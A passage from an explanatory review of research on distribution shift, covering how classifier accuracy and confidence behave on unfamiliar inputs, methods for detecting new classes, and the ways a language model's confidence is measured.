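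Their theoretical explanation treats each class as a round cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions. A shift moves the clouds' centres closer together, changes their spread and pushes them in a random direction. In so many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the direction a linear classifier uses, so the push hardly affects its answers. Accuracy after the shift then depends almost entirely on accuracy before it.

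This explanation works only if the direction of the shift has nothing to do with the model. Miller and colleagues point out that the relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. A change of background has a similar effect without any adversary. Putting waterbirds on land alters the feature that networks rely on too heavily, so there is little reason to expect the explanation to hold for the gull in the forest.

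### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. One was Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of breast cancer tissue, where the task is to decide whether an image contains tumour. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the test images came from a hospital not used in training. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

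Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) examined this dataset more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (ID means in-distribution and OOD means out-of-distribution). They retrained only the last layer of each of ten networks already trained on the dataset, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, the versions that were more accurate at the training hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one.

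The differences in accuracy at the training hospitals were small, so the study also used a training method that pushes 24 copies of the last layer to rely on different features. This produced a much wider range of models. Up to a point, accuracy at the training hospitals and at the new hospital rose together. Beyond that point, higher accuracy at the training hospitals came with lower accuracy at the new one.

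Earlier studies could easily have missed this downward trend. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The plot then showed only that models with similar accuracy at the training hospitals differed in accuracy at the new one. They also found inverse relationships, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

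Researchers who follow the guidelines for many benchmarks and choose between models by their accuracy on familiar cases may therefore reject the models that would do best after a shift. But with ordinary training on Camelyon17, the downward trend covered only a narrow range of accuracies, so the finding is a stronger reason for caution when choosing between nearly equal models than when choosing a good model over a poor one.

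In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that models with higher accuracy on familiar cases can have lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In their experiments, this happened only when the training data contained both a shortcut feature and wrong labels, and the network fit those labels perfectly.

They tested this on satellite images showing 30 kinds of object, with the region of the world correlated with the kind of object in the training data. They added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and fine-tuned more than 400 networks. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, higher accuracy on the training distribution correlated with lower accuracy on the ordinary test set. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when networks did not fit all the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early.

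Memorising wrong labels might do this because it makes the network rely on irrelevant features. If a picture of a bridge is labelled "airport", nothing about the bridge predicts that label, so the network has to fit it using some incidental detail, such as an odd patch of colour. After many such labels, the network gives a little weight to each of many irrelevant features, and a shift in the data can change a lot of them at once.

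Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. In the simplest case, the classifier gives weights of the same size w to k irrelevant features. The shift moves each of these features against its weight by γ on average, with random variation σ. If C is the highest score that the classifier gives to any case on the positive side of its boundary, each such case ends up on the wrong side with a probability of at least

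1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(wγ − C/k)² / (2σ²w²)

The theorem applies when C is no larger than kwγ. Suppose w and σ are 1, γ is 0.2 and C is 10. The probability of an error is then at least 39% with 100 irrelevant features and at least 99.8% with 400. Each feature shifts by only a fifth of its own random variation, but the shifts add up across features, while the random variation largely cancels out.

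More data may make this worse, because a larger dataset contains more labelling mistakes if the error rate stays the same. In simulations with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger datasets raised accuracy on the training distribution but lowered it after the shift. A noise probability of 0.5 is extreme, however, and on a dataset of coloured digits, higher accuracy on the training distribution went with lower accuracy after the shift only at the higher noise levels. Wrong labels are common in web data, but these experiments do not show that ordinary amounts of them cause this pattern in practice.

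The usual benchmarks may not be a fair test. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the line appears because most benchmarks lack harmful changes in shortcut features. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the line, which they take as a sign that these datasets are unsuitable for measuring reliance on shortcuts.

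Many of the shifts in the benchmarks come from real cameras, satellites and hospitals, so harmful changes in shortcuts may be uncommon. To find out, someone would have to measure how often such changes occur where people use the models. The benchmarks can't provide that number, because researchers did not choose them as a random sample of real use.

Models that are more accurate on the training distribution can do better on a benchmark of unfamiliar cases overall and still do worse on many of those cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such cases. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on each dataset, recorded which test pictures each model got right, and used a search procedure to choose a group of test pictures on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution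 did worse.

In one dataset, the models learned to name animals photographed by cameras at three locations, and the test pictures came from a fourth. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.89 across all the test pictures, but −0.77 on a group of about 1,000 of them (16%). This group included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the remaining pictures included bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight, much like the training pictures.

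These were not just the hardest pictures, since the correlation was close to zero when the researchers picked the pictures that models most often got wrong. The size of the groups also varied between datasets. With a correlation of −0.3 as the cut-off, the group included about half of the comments in a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, but only 6% of the pictures in a dataset of drawings and photographs.

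A search for negative correlations tends to find some by chance, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the pictures using one set of models and tested the result on another. This is good evidence that the pattern holds for other models, but weaker evidence that it holds for other pictures, because the test used the same pictures that the search selected. Many of the groups have recognisable features in common, like the infrared shots, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

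### Models trained on much of the internet

All of these studies compare a known training set with a known test set. This comparison is harder for large multimodal models, which learn from huge collections of text and pictures and answer questions about images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, tested 15 models on 20 datasets without giving them any examples first.

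On 11 datasets of mostly everyday objects, animals and scenes, Gemini 1.5 averaged 81.6%, compared with 75.7% for the best earlier methods on each dataset. On nine datasets of medical images and molecules, Gemini 1.5 averaged 45.6% and GPT-4 42.6%. Random guessing would score 38.3%, and specialised methods 79.9%. On the breast cancer images, GPT-4 scored 47.2%, slightly below random guessing.

On a dataset of skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 was right 57.1% of the time and GPT-4 48.7%, when guessing would score 14.3%. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the models' answers as near-random on all of the medical and molecular datasets. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are an outdated measure of what current systems can do. The experiments on the cause of the failures are more useful.

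One possible cause was that the models did not understand the question. Explaining the field and the categories in the prompt made little difference to most models' average accuracy, but it lowered GPT-4's by 22.8 percentage points. With the explanation, GPT-4's accuracy was only 2.3% on one task with two possible answers. Random guessing would get about half right, so GPT-4 may often have failed to give a valid answer, which may partly explain its low average.

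Another possibility was that the models could not extract the relevant features from the images. To test this, the researchers used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When CLIP classified the images directly, its accuracy was 50.0% on lung scans and 21.9% on skin lesions. When they trained a simple linear classifier on CLIP's internal description of the same kinds of image, accuracy rose to 83.0% and 84.0%. CLIP had therefore extracted the relevant features. The image components of the openly available multimodal models gave comparable results.

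Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a "mapping deficiency", meaning that the models extract the features but haven't learned which features go with which names. If so, a few labelled examples in the prompt should help. With eight examples, Gemini's accuracy on lung scans rose from 54.3% to 81.3%, and GPT-4's on a set of chest X-rays rose from 45.3% to 84.3%. Examples from a different domain, such as another source of images, helped almost as much.

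But examples did not consistently help with molecules, and on the breast cancer images both models were slightly less accurate with eight examples than with none. A missing link between features and names probably explains the results on some of these tasks, but only partly explains them on others. The tests also could not directly examine the internal features of GPT-4 or Gemini.

Examples can also introduce shortcuts. In another experiment, the researchers chose examples in which each category came from one domain, then reversed the pairing in the test. On coloured digits, GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 89.6% with no examples to 49.0% with two, and was 80.3% with eight. On pictures in different styles, its accuracy dropped from 85% with no examples to 73% with two but reached 97% with eight, so these examples did not always lower accuracy.

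Fine-tuning can produce a trade-off like the one Teney and colleagues found. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that fine-tuning two smaller multimodal models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, on a larger share of misleading cases raised their accuracy on types of shortcut absent from the fine-tuning data, but lowered their accuracy on ordinary cases.

Another possible explanation for the good results on everyday images, which Zhang and colleagues raise themselves, is that similar images were in the training data. The images would then be unfamiliar only relative to the older, smaller training sets. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) that developers often do not disclose their training data, so outsiders can't compare a new case with the training distribution.

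They add that such models learn in several stages, so a case can be familiar from one stage but not from another. A request for code in an unusual format may resemble plenty of the original training text but nothing in the later training on following instructions. If the model fails, it may lack practice with the format rather than knowledge of programming.

One way to test accuracy on unfamiliar cases is to use situations that are new to everyone. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) does this with a set of novel environments, all of which people can solve. At its release in March, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to an April revision. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's context,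 the material available to it as it works.

These scores are strong evidence against the view that such models can only handle situations close to their training examples, but they don't show what caused the improvement. The March and September scores come from different models, and developers had known the general style of the test for months, so the later models may have had more relevant practice even if the individual environments were new to them. Distinguishing better generalisation from more practice would take tests in a style that no developer had seen.

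Much of the difference between the two September scores came from the software around the model, which makes it harder to say that a model has a single level of accuracy on unfamiliar cases. Wang, Liu and colleagues make the related argument that when a fact postdates a model's training, no adjustment based only on the unlabelled new cases can supply it, but a system that looks it up can answer correctly. For ARC-AGI-3, the 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models, and the 99.9% shows what one model could do with software suited to it.

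### X-rays from another hospital

A drop in accuracy matters more in medicine than in most fields, and an average can be especially misleading there. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched chest X-rays as well as animal photographs. They trained 1,800 models on four collections of X-rays from different sources to decide whether an image shows any abnormal finding, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. These were research models and were not in clinical use.

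Overall, models that did better on the familiar collections also did better on the new one, with a correlation of 0.86. But the search found a group of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the area around the heart. A hospital that chose a model by its results on the familiar collections could therefore get one that does worse on these patients.

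Accuracy on most of the images can move in the opposite direction from overall accuracy. The other 16,433 images make up 23% of the total, so if accuracy on the large group falls by one percentage point between two models, accuracy on the small group has to rise by more than 3.3 points for overall accuracy to improve. The models must therefore have differed much more on the small group than on the large one.

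X-rays without findings made up 39% of the group and 38% of the full set, so a different balance between normal and abnormal images does not explain the reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, although the correlation alone does not show which ones. Before adopting a model, a hospital could check for this problem by labelling some of its own X-rays and measuring the model's accuracy separately for each condition.

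## What an image classifier's confidence measures when it meets something new

Labelling local X-rays takes time, and a hospital would have to repeat the work whenever its scanners or patients changed. The hospital could do less labelling if the classifier's confidence dropped on the cases it was likely to get wrong. Whether this happens depends on the logits (the raw scores for each class) that the network computes for an input unlike its training examples.

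Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies each term in the softmax formula by the same number, which cancels out when the formula divides by the sum of the terms. With two classes, the result simplifies to

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

where the gap is the higher logit minus the lower one. A gap of 0 gives 50% confidence, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. With more classes, the denominator has one exponential term for each rival class. Confidence on a new input is therefore high whenever one logit is well ahead of the others, whatever the reason for its lead.

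### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for networks built from ReLU units, a very common kind, this lead grows without limit as inputs move further away. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise.

As long as the same units pass on their input and the rest stay at zero, the network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The weights change only when a unit switches on or off. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, so it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own weights. Each region has flat sides, and a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it.

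Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves away from the origin along a straight line. Once the line has left a region it can't return, because the stretch in between would then have to lie inside the region as well. There are only finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From that point on, the logit of class k is

f_k(αx) = α s_k + a_k

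where s_k and a_k no longer change. The class with the largest s pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to α, and its confidence approaches 100%.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance. At distance 2 the gap is 1, so confidence is 73%. At distance 10 the gap is 5 and confidence is 99.3%, although the input looks no more like either class than it did at distance 2.

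The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in the final region, since the gap between their logits would then stay constant. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would violate this condition unless its output were constant. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all logits by a constant. If the constant is 10, the gap in the example grows by 0.05 per unit, and confidence reaches 99.3% at distance 100 instead of 10.

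Some other designs avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of contributions from the training examples, and each contribution shrinks as the input gets farther from that example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so all classes get about the same probability.

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a picture can't move arbitrarily far away. They tested how much this matters by multiplying the pixel values of random-noise pictures until the network gave 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the median multiplier was 8.1. Most of the resulting pictures had values outside the permitted range, but when the researchers cut those values back to fit, the network still gave over 95% confidence on 99.9% of the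 pictures. With a multiplier of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, so a typical picture in this test was mostly white with scattered specks.

Photographs of other subjects had a milder effect. The same network's average confidence was 94.9% on ordinary test pictures, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 73.8% on photographs of classrooms. CIFAR-10 has no class for house numbers or classrooms, so every answer on those photographs was wrong. Confidence was therefore badly calibrated on the new pictures, but it still distinguished CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.85.

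Hein and colleagues then added noise pictures to the training data and penalised the network for high confidence on them, or on the variation near each one that produced the highest confidence they could find. This barely affected accuracy on CIFAR-10. Confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, equivalent to an even guess among ten classes, and confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%. Confidence on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with different classes, stayed at 76.4%. Training on noise thus lowered confidence on images that were very different from the training pictures, but not on images that resembled them. The theorem still held, since a median multiplier of 45.3 again produced 99.9% confidence on noise.

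### Drift towards a constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less familiar, networks' outputs usually drifted towards one constant guess. Many researchers had taken results like those above to mean that networks are erratic and overconfident on anything unfamiliar, which the paper calls the prevailing belief. Among the works that found networks bad at representing their own uncertainty, it cites Ovadia and co-workers' 2019 evaluation of uncertainty under dataset shift.

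The constant guess is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network gave it for every input. For an ordinary classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. On CIFAR-10, where all classes are equally common, it is 10% for each class.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, most containing photographs and one containing Amazon reviews, and tested them on shifted data such as corrupted photographs and sketches. They measured the size of each shift with a second classifier, much as Ben-David and colleagues did to estimate divergence. The larger the shift, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant guess.

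Averaging the outputs directly could have been misleading. If a network assigns ten pictures to ten different classes with 100% confidence each, its average output is 10% per class, which looks like the constant guess. The researchers avoided this by measuring each output's distance from the constant guess before averaging. They also trained networks to predict a number and its likely spread, and the predicted spread widened as the shift grew, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

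Kang and colleagues propose an explanation based on how each layer works. A layer multiplies the signal from the previous layer by learned weights and then adds learned constants, called biases. The weights respond strongly to only a few directions in the signal, and training inputs produce signals mostly in those directions. When the researchers rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs, more of the signal lay in directions to which the weights barely respond. Less of it got through each of the later layers, so the output came to depend mainly on the biases. When the researchers replaced the signal at one of the last layers with zeros, so that only the biases determined the output, the result was very close to the constant guess.

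Both results can be true because Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns how far away an input is, while this explanation concerns its direction. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis limits inputs to a length of at most 1. Within that limit, an input in an unfamiliar direction may produce a gap of only 0.01 between two logits, which means 50.2% confidence. But the networks it analyses have no biases before the last layer, so an input 1,000 times as long produces a gap of 10 and over 99.99% confidence. Sketches and noisy photographs mainly change the input's direction, since their pixel values stay within the usual range.

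The drift can also stop well short of the constant guess. Hein and colleagues' network had 73.8% confidence on classrooms, compared with 94.9% on familiar pictures and 10% for the constant guess. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network, and they acknowledge that they can't yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

A classifier might still be confident even if its predictions drifted all the way to the constant guess. More than three-quarters of the Waterbirds training pictures show landbirds, so the constant guess there is "landbird" with over 75% confidence. The classifier could therefore be more confident that a gull is a landbird when the picture is blurry than when it is moderately clear.

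Kang and colleagues show that designers can choose a safer constant guess. Suppose a classifier gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. On CIFAR-10, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. On very unfamiliar inputs, a network trained to predict the points for each option will therefore drift towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it will abstain. In their tests, such networks abstained more often as the inputs shifted further from the training data, and they earned more points than ordinary classifiers. But those ordinary classifiers never abstained. A tougher comparison would use a classifier that abstains whenever its confidence is below 80%, the level at which the expected gain from answering is zero.

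### The familiarity hypothesis

An earlier explanation of the drop in confidence, from research on detecting new classes, concerns individual features rather than the overall strength of the signal.

With simple measurements, new classes often stand out as extreme values. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, give the example of three iris species. If a classifier has learned only the two with long petals, flowers of the third species are outliers because their petals are much shorter. Researchers also looked for outliers in the features that deep networks compute from images, but this worked less well than looking at the highest logit. If the highest logit was low, the object probably belonged to a new class.

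The familiarity hypothesis is that this method works mainly by registering the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all by registering the presence of new ones. The last layer of a network computes the logit of class k from features z_j and weights w_kj:

logit_k = Σ w_kj z_j

Suppose a bird classifier has learned four features of a waterbird's shape. When active, each adds 0.5 to the "waterbird" logit and subtracts 0.5 from the "landbird" logit. If we ignore the background, a gull activates all four, so the logits are 2 and −2 and the confidence is 98%. A squirrel activates perhaps one, so the logits are 0.5 and −0.5 and the confidence is 73%. The squirrel's bushy tail has no effect because the network never learned a feature for it.

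Dietterich and Guyer checked whether new objects activate fewer features than familiar ones. They trained a network on six classes of CIFAR-10 and tested it on all ten. Pictures from the six known classes activated an average of about 10 features above a strength of 1, while pictures from the four new classes activated about 6.

To find out which features were responsible, they used photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They trained a network on eight classes, including birds, dogs and trains, then blurred the objects in some pictures and left the background sharp. Any feature whose activity changed had to depend at least partly on the object. They then showed the network objects from seven new classes, such as cats and cars, and compared each feature's contribution to the top logit with its usual contribution.

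For the new object with the lowest top logit, features that normally respond to the object and support the class accounted for 6.2 points of the shortfall. Features that normally turn off when the object is present, and count against the class when active, accounted for 1.1 points. The other object-related features accounted for 0.2. Across all 857 pictures of new objects, the missing supporting features explained nearly all the variation in how new the objects seemed. These sums leave out features that respond only to the background, so they don't show how much a familiar background can raise the logit of a new object.

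Dietterich and Guyer also derived predictions from the hypothesis. One was that the top logit would detect new classes better than Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an object's features are from the average of the nearest class, allowing for how much the features usually vary. Mahalanobis distance takes every feature into account, while a logit gives most weight to the features that matter for its class. The top logit should therefore do better if the absence of those features is what signals a new class. On CIFAR-10, the top logit had an AUROC of 0.883 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.597. The top logit also did better on the other datasets in the comparison, and on one of them Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing.

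Distance in a network's representation may not reliably show how unfamiliar a case is. Bonnasse-Gahot found distance to the nearest training example useful, but he tested it on new pictures of known classes. In several networks that Dietterich and Guyer discuss, training had pushed the known classes outwards into separate clusters, while new objects mostly stayed near the centre. A new object near the centre has weak features, but it is not necessarily especially far from every cluster.

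Confidence did almost as well as the top logit on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.878. The two can differ because the softmax uses only the gaps between logits and ignores their overall level. That level could have been arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the training loss. Dietterich and Guyer explain that the level carries information because standard training starts with small weights and keeps them small, so the weights on each feature add up to about zero across the classes.

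The hypothesis also implies that a network can't detect a kind of variation that its training data lacked. Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens among black-and-white lines that were either all vertical or all horizontal. The kittens became virtually blind to contours at right angles to those lines.

More varied training should therefore help, even if it never includes the new classes. To test this, Dietterich and Guyer picked 10 classes of CIFAR-100 as the known ones and another 10 as the new ones. A network trained on only the known classes detected the new ones with an AUROC of 0.757. A second network, trained on the remaining 80 classes as well, reached 0.886, although its score still used only the logits of the 10 known classes. Many of its features were more specialised, as Dietterich and Guyer had expected. But the second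 network also trained on far more pictures, which may have improved its features in other ways.

### When the familiar features mislead

If low confidence means that familiar features are missing, anything that hides them will make a known object seem new. Dietterich and Guyer tested this by blurring the known objects in their photographs and comparing them with sharp pictures of new objects. The top logit was already a weak detector of new objects in these photographs, with an AUROC of 0.671, and blurring reduced that to 0.540, barely better than guessing.

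The opposite mistake should occur when a new object appears beside a familiar one. A gull next to a squirrel still activates all the gull features, so the top logit stays high and the squirrel goes unnoticed. Dietterich and Guyer argue that this should happen but did not measure it. They suggest first finding the separate objects in a picture, then scoring each one. They also predicted that a new object would be easy to disguise deliberately. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* that small, calculated changes to a picture can easily raise its top logit.

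A more common difficulty is that a new class may look like a known one. An object from such a class activates most of the familiar features, so the network mistakes it for the known class with high confidence. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, call this the familiarity trap. In their example, a mushroom classifier may meet a poisonous species that looks much like an edible one from its training data.

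They measured the effect on a collection of photographs of 10,000 species. They trained a network on 745 species of birds and then showed it species it had never seen, ordered by how closely they were related to the known birds. They repeated the experiment with 1,501 species of insects. The networks started from random weights, because pretraining on other photographs might have taught them features of the supposedly new species.

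For the closest relatives, the top logit had an AUROC of 68.0% on birds and 75.3% on insects. Detection generally improved as the new species became more distant, but it got worse for the most distant group, plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that this may be because plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs, so the networks accidentally learned plant features that a picture of a plant alone could activate.

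That explanation is untested, but it would fit the earlier experiments on availability. A large patch of leaves gives a network many familiar features, and the top logit does not show whether those features are related to birds.

Networks that had learned to name species were somewhat better at detecting new groups than networks that had learned to name only the genus, family or order, even when the new birds belonged to a different order from all the known ones. This agrees with Dietterich and Guyer's finding that more specific features improve detection.

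Lang and colleagues also tried to reduce the familiarity trap. They trained networks to tell species apart while penalising representations that made the larger group easy to identify. This aimed to make the networks rely less on features shared by many related species. The AUROC for detecting the closest relatives rose from 68.0% to 69.9% on birds and from 75.3% to 76.6% on insects, but detection of more distant classes got worse.

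### Using the unfamiliar features as well

Missing features are an unreliable sign, so measuring directly what is new about a picture would help. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, do this with a novelty score, which measures how much of the picture the network has failed to use. They use it alongside a familiarity score, which measures how far the picture's features are from those of the two nearest training pictures.

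The novelty score requires a B-cos network, a type of network whose calculations for any one picture reduce to a single set of weights. Training encourages these weights to line up with the parts of the picture that affect the output. If they line up poorly with the whole picture, much of its content probably had little effect on the output. The score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the weights and the picture, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction.

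In one test by Sivaprasad and Fritz, each network learned a single normal class and then had to detect the most similar class from another collection. For dogs and wolves, adding the novelty score raised the result from 0.78 to 0.91. For trucks and pickup trucks, it stayed at 0.83, possibly because they differ in few features. Sivaprasad and Fritz also report that the novelty score reduced errors by about 40% on harder tests. This figure needs caution because they describe the errors as missed anomalies in one place and as false alarms in another. They also chose the cut-off using the right answers, which nobody would have in practice.

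Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, look for the missing information in the last layer of ordinary networks. To tell known classes apart, a network gives each class large weights on some features and weights close to zero on most others. An unfamiliar object may strongly activate features the network normally uses for other classes, but these have small weights for the predicted class, so they hardly affect the top logit. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this the attenuation hypothesis.

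An object can differ greatly from the typical members of a class and still have almost the same logit. Suppose a class has a weight of 1 on one feature and 0.01 on another. A typical member has strengths of 8 and 0 on these features, so its logit is 8. A new object with strengths of 8 and 10 has a logit of 8.1. Judged by its logit, the new object fits the class slightly better than the typical member does, even though its strength on the second feature is far from typical.

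COSTARR therefore compares the features both before and after the weights have muted them. It joins the raw features F and the weighted features H into one long list, and measures the angle between this list and the average list for the class:

similarity = ½ (1 + cosine of the angle)

score = similarity × top logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1

In the example, the typical member's list is (8, 0, 8, 0) and the new object's is (8, 10, 8, 0.1). If the class's average list matches the typical member's, the typical member has a similarity of 1 and the new object about 0.87. The method can be added to any trained network with this kind of final layer, and it takes little extra computing.

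For one ImageNet class, the known pictures had an average top logit of 8.96, while the new pictures that the network most confidently put in that class averaged 8.14. Their average COSTARR scores were proportionally much further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37. Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested the method on five networks trained on ImageNet, some of them far larger than those in the earlier studies. They measured overall accuracy on a mixture of known and new classes, using a cut-off they had chosen beforehand on other data.

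On a set of new pictures that researchers built to avoid overlap with ImageNet, COSTARR raised this accuracy to 69.3% with an older network, ResNet-50, compared with 67.5% for ordinary confidence and 64.1% for the top logit. With a newer network, Hiera-H, it reached 78.8%, compared with 75.8% for the best earlier method, PostMax. With another, ConvNeXtV2-H, it beat PostMax by only 0.1 percentage points. Across all the networks, the improvements were statistically significant but mostly small.

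Using either the raw or the weighted features alone gave worse results overall than the full method. The weighted features alone did much worse on ResNet-50, but on Hiera-H both versions came within half a percentage point of the full method on the researchers' second measure. This is reasonable evidence that logits discard useful information, but the amount depends on the network.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also cast doubt on part of the evidence for the familiarity hypothesis. Dietterich and Guyer, like several studies they cite, had found that new objects have weaker features than known ones. PostMax divides the top logit by the overall strength of the features, which helps only if new objects have stronger features. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that neither pattern is consistent, because some known classes have weaker features than new objects and others have stronger ones. The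 logit can still fall if a new object's strong features carry little weight for the class. But the inconsistency means that weaker signals overall, which are also central to Kang and colleagues' explanation, are not a general sign of unfamiliar objects.

The test data can also distort comparisons between detectors. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite Bitterwolf and co-workers, who found that 59.5% of Places, a popular source of supposedly new pictures, overlapped with classes in ImageNet. A detector scores worse when it correctly recognises a known object in one of these pictures.

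### New classes and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of new classes would miss many of a classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and a camera takes 100 photographs, 95 of birds and 5 of squirrels. If the classifier gets 10 of the birds wrong, the detector would remove the 5 squirrels but leave those 10 errors, because both kinds of bird are known classes. A detector that flags any unfamiliar input could discard a sketch of a gull that the classifier had labelled correctly.

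Rabinowitz and colleagues try to address both problems by interpreting the COSTARR score as an estimate of the probability that an object belongs to a known class and that the network has named it correctly. This assumes that the rescaled top logit is a good estimate of the probability that the object belongs to the chosen class. They say the scores need not be well calibrated as long as they rank the images correctly.

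Familiar but misleading features can disrupt that order too. In the example of the bird classifier with four shape features, suppose that a forest background shifts the gap between the logits by 6 towards "landbird". A gull's shape contributes 4 towards "waterbird", so in a forest the net gap is 2 towards "landbird", and the classifier calls the gull a landbird with 88% confidence. The squirrel's single familiar feature contributes only 1 towards "waterbird", so in the same forest its net gap is 5 towards "landbird", and the classifier calls it a landbird with 99.3% confidence. A cut-off at 90% would discard the gull and keep the squirrel.

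## What a language model's confidence follows

An image classifier computes one probability for each class, so it is clear which number to call its confidence. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, and researchers use at least four measures of its confidence. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) lists these as token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, probes of the model's internal activity, and percentages that the model writes in its output. The four measures can differ widely for the same answer.

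### Four readings of confidence

Language models write one token at a time and compute a probability for every possible next token. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 give a confidence of 0.8. This takes almost no extra computing, but it partly measures how predictable the wording is. If a model is equally likely to answer "Paris" or "The capital is Paris", the first token of each gets a probability of only about 0.5, although both answers are right.

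A stated percentage is what the model writes when someone asks how likely its answer is to be right. Anyone can get one, even from a model they can only reach over the internet. But the percentage is generated text, and training can raise or lower it without changing the answers.

To measure agreement, one asks the model the same question several times and takes the share of matching answers as its confidence, so seven matching answers out of ten give 70%. This method misses any mistake that the model makes consistently. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested agreement with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the result it should predict, where 0 is perfect. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, increasing the number of repeated answers from 5 to 20 made the score slightly worse on the general-knowledge questions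 of TriviaQA, from 0.127 to 0.141.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answers will be right. Yang and colleagues' probe reads the activations once the model has processed the question, and takes less compute than generating one token. It needs access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers.

A probe can have a good Brier score without showing which answers are more likely to be right. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B was right only 3.1% of the time. Its stated percentages had a Brier score of 0.467, worse than the 0.311 for random numbers, while the probe scored 0.031. The probe scored well because it predicted that nearly all the answers were wrong, but its rank correlation with the model's real chance of success on each question was only 0.03. For gpt-oss-20b, the stated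 percentages had a correlation of 0.33 and the probe 0.16, so the best measure of confidence also depends on the model.

A model's Brier score also depends on whether its confidence is about the question or one particular answer. Suppose a model gets a question right on 70% of its attempts. A confidence of 0.7 before it answers is then a perfect forecast of its success rate, with a Brier score of 0. The same forecast has an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 when judged against single answers, which are either right or wrong. Yang and colleagues prove that the difference between the two scores always equals the variance of the answers' correctness, which is p(1 − p) for a success rate of p. So a Brier score from a study of questions isn't comparable with one from a study of single answers.

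### Familiar names and unknown facts

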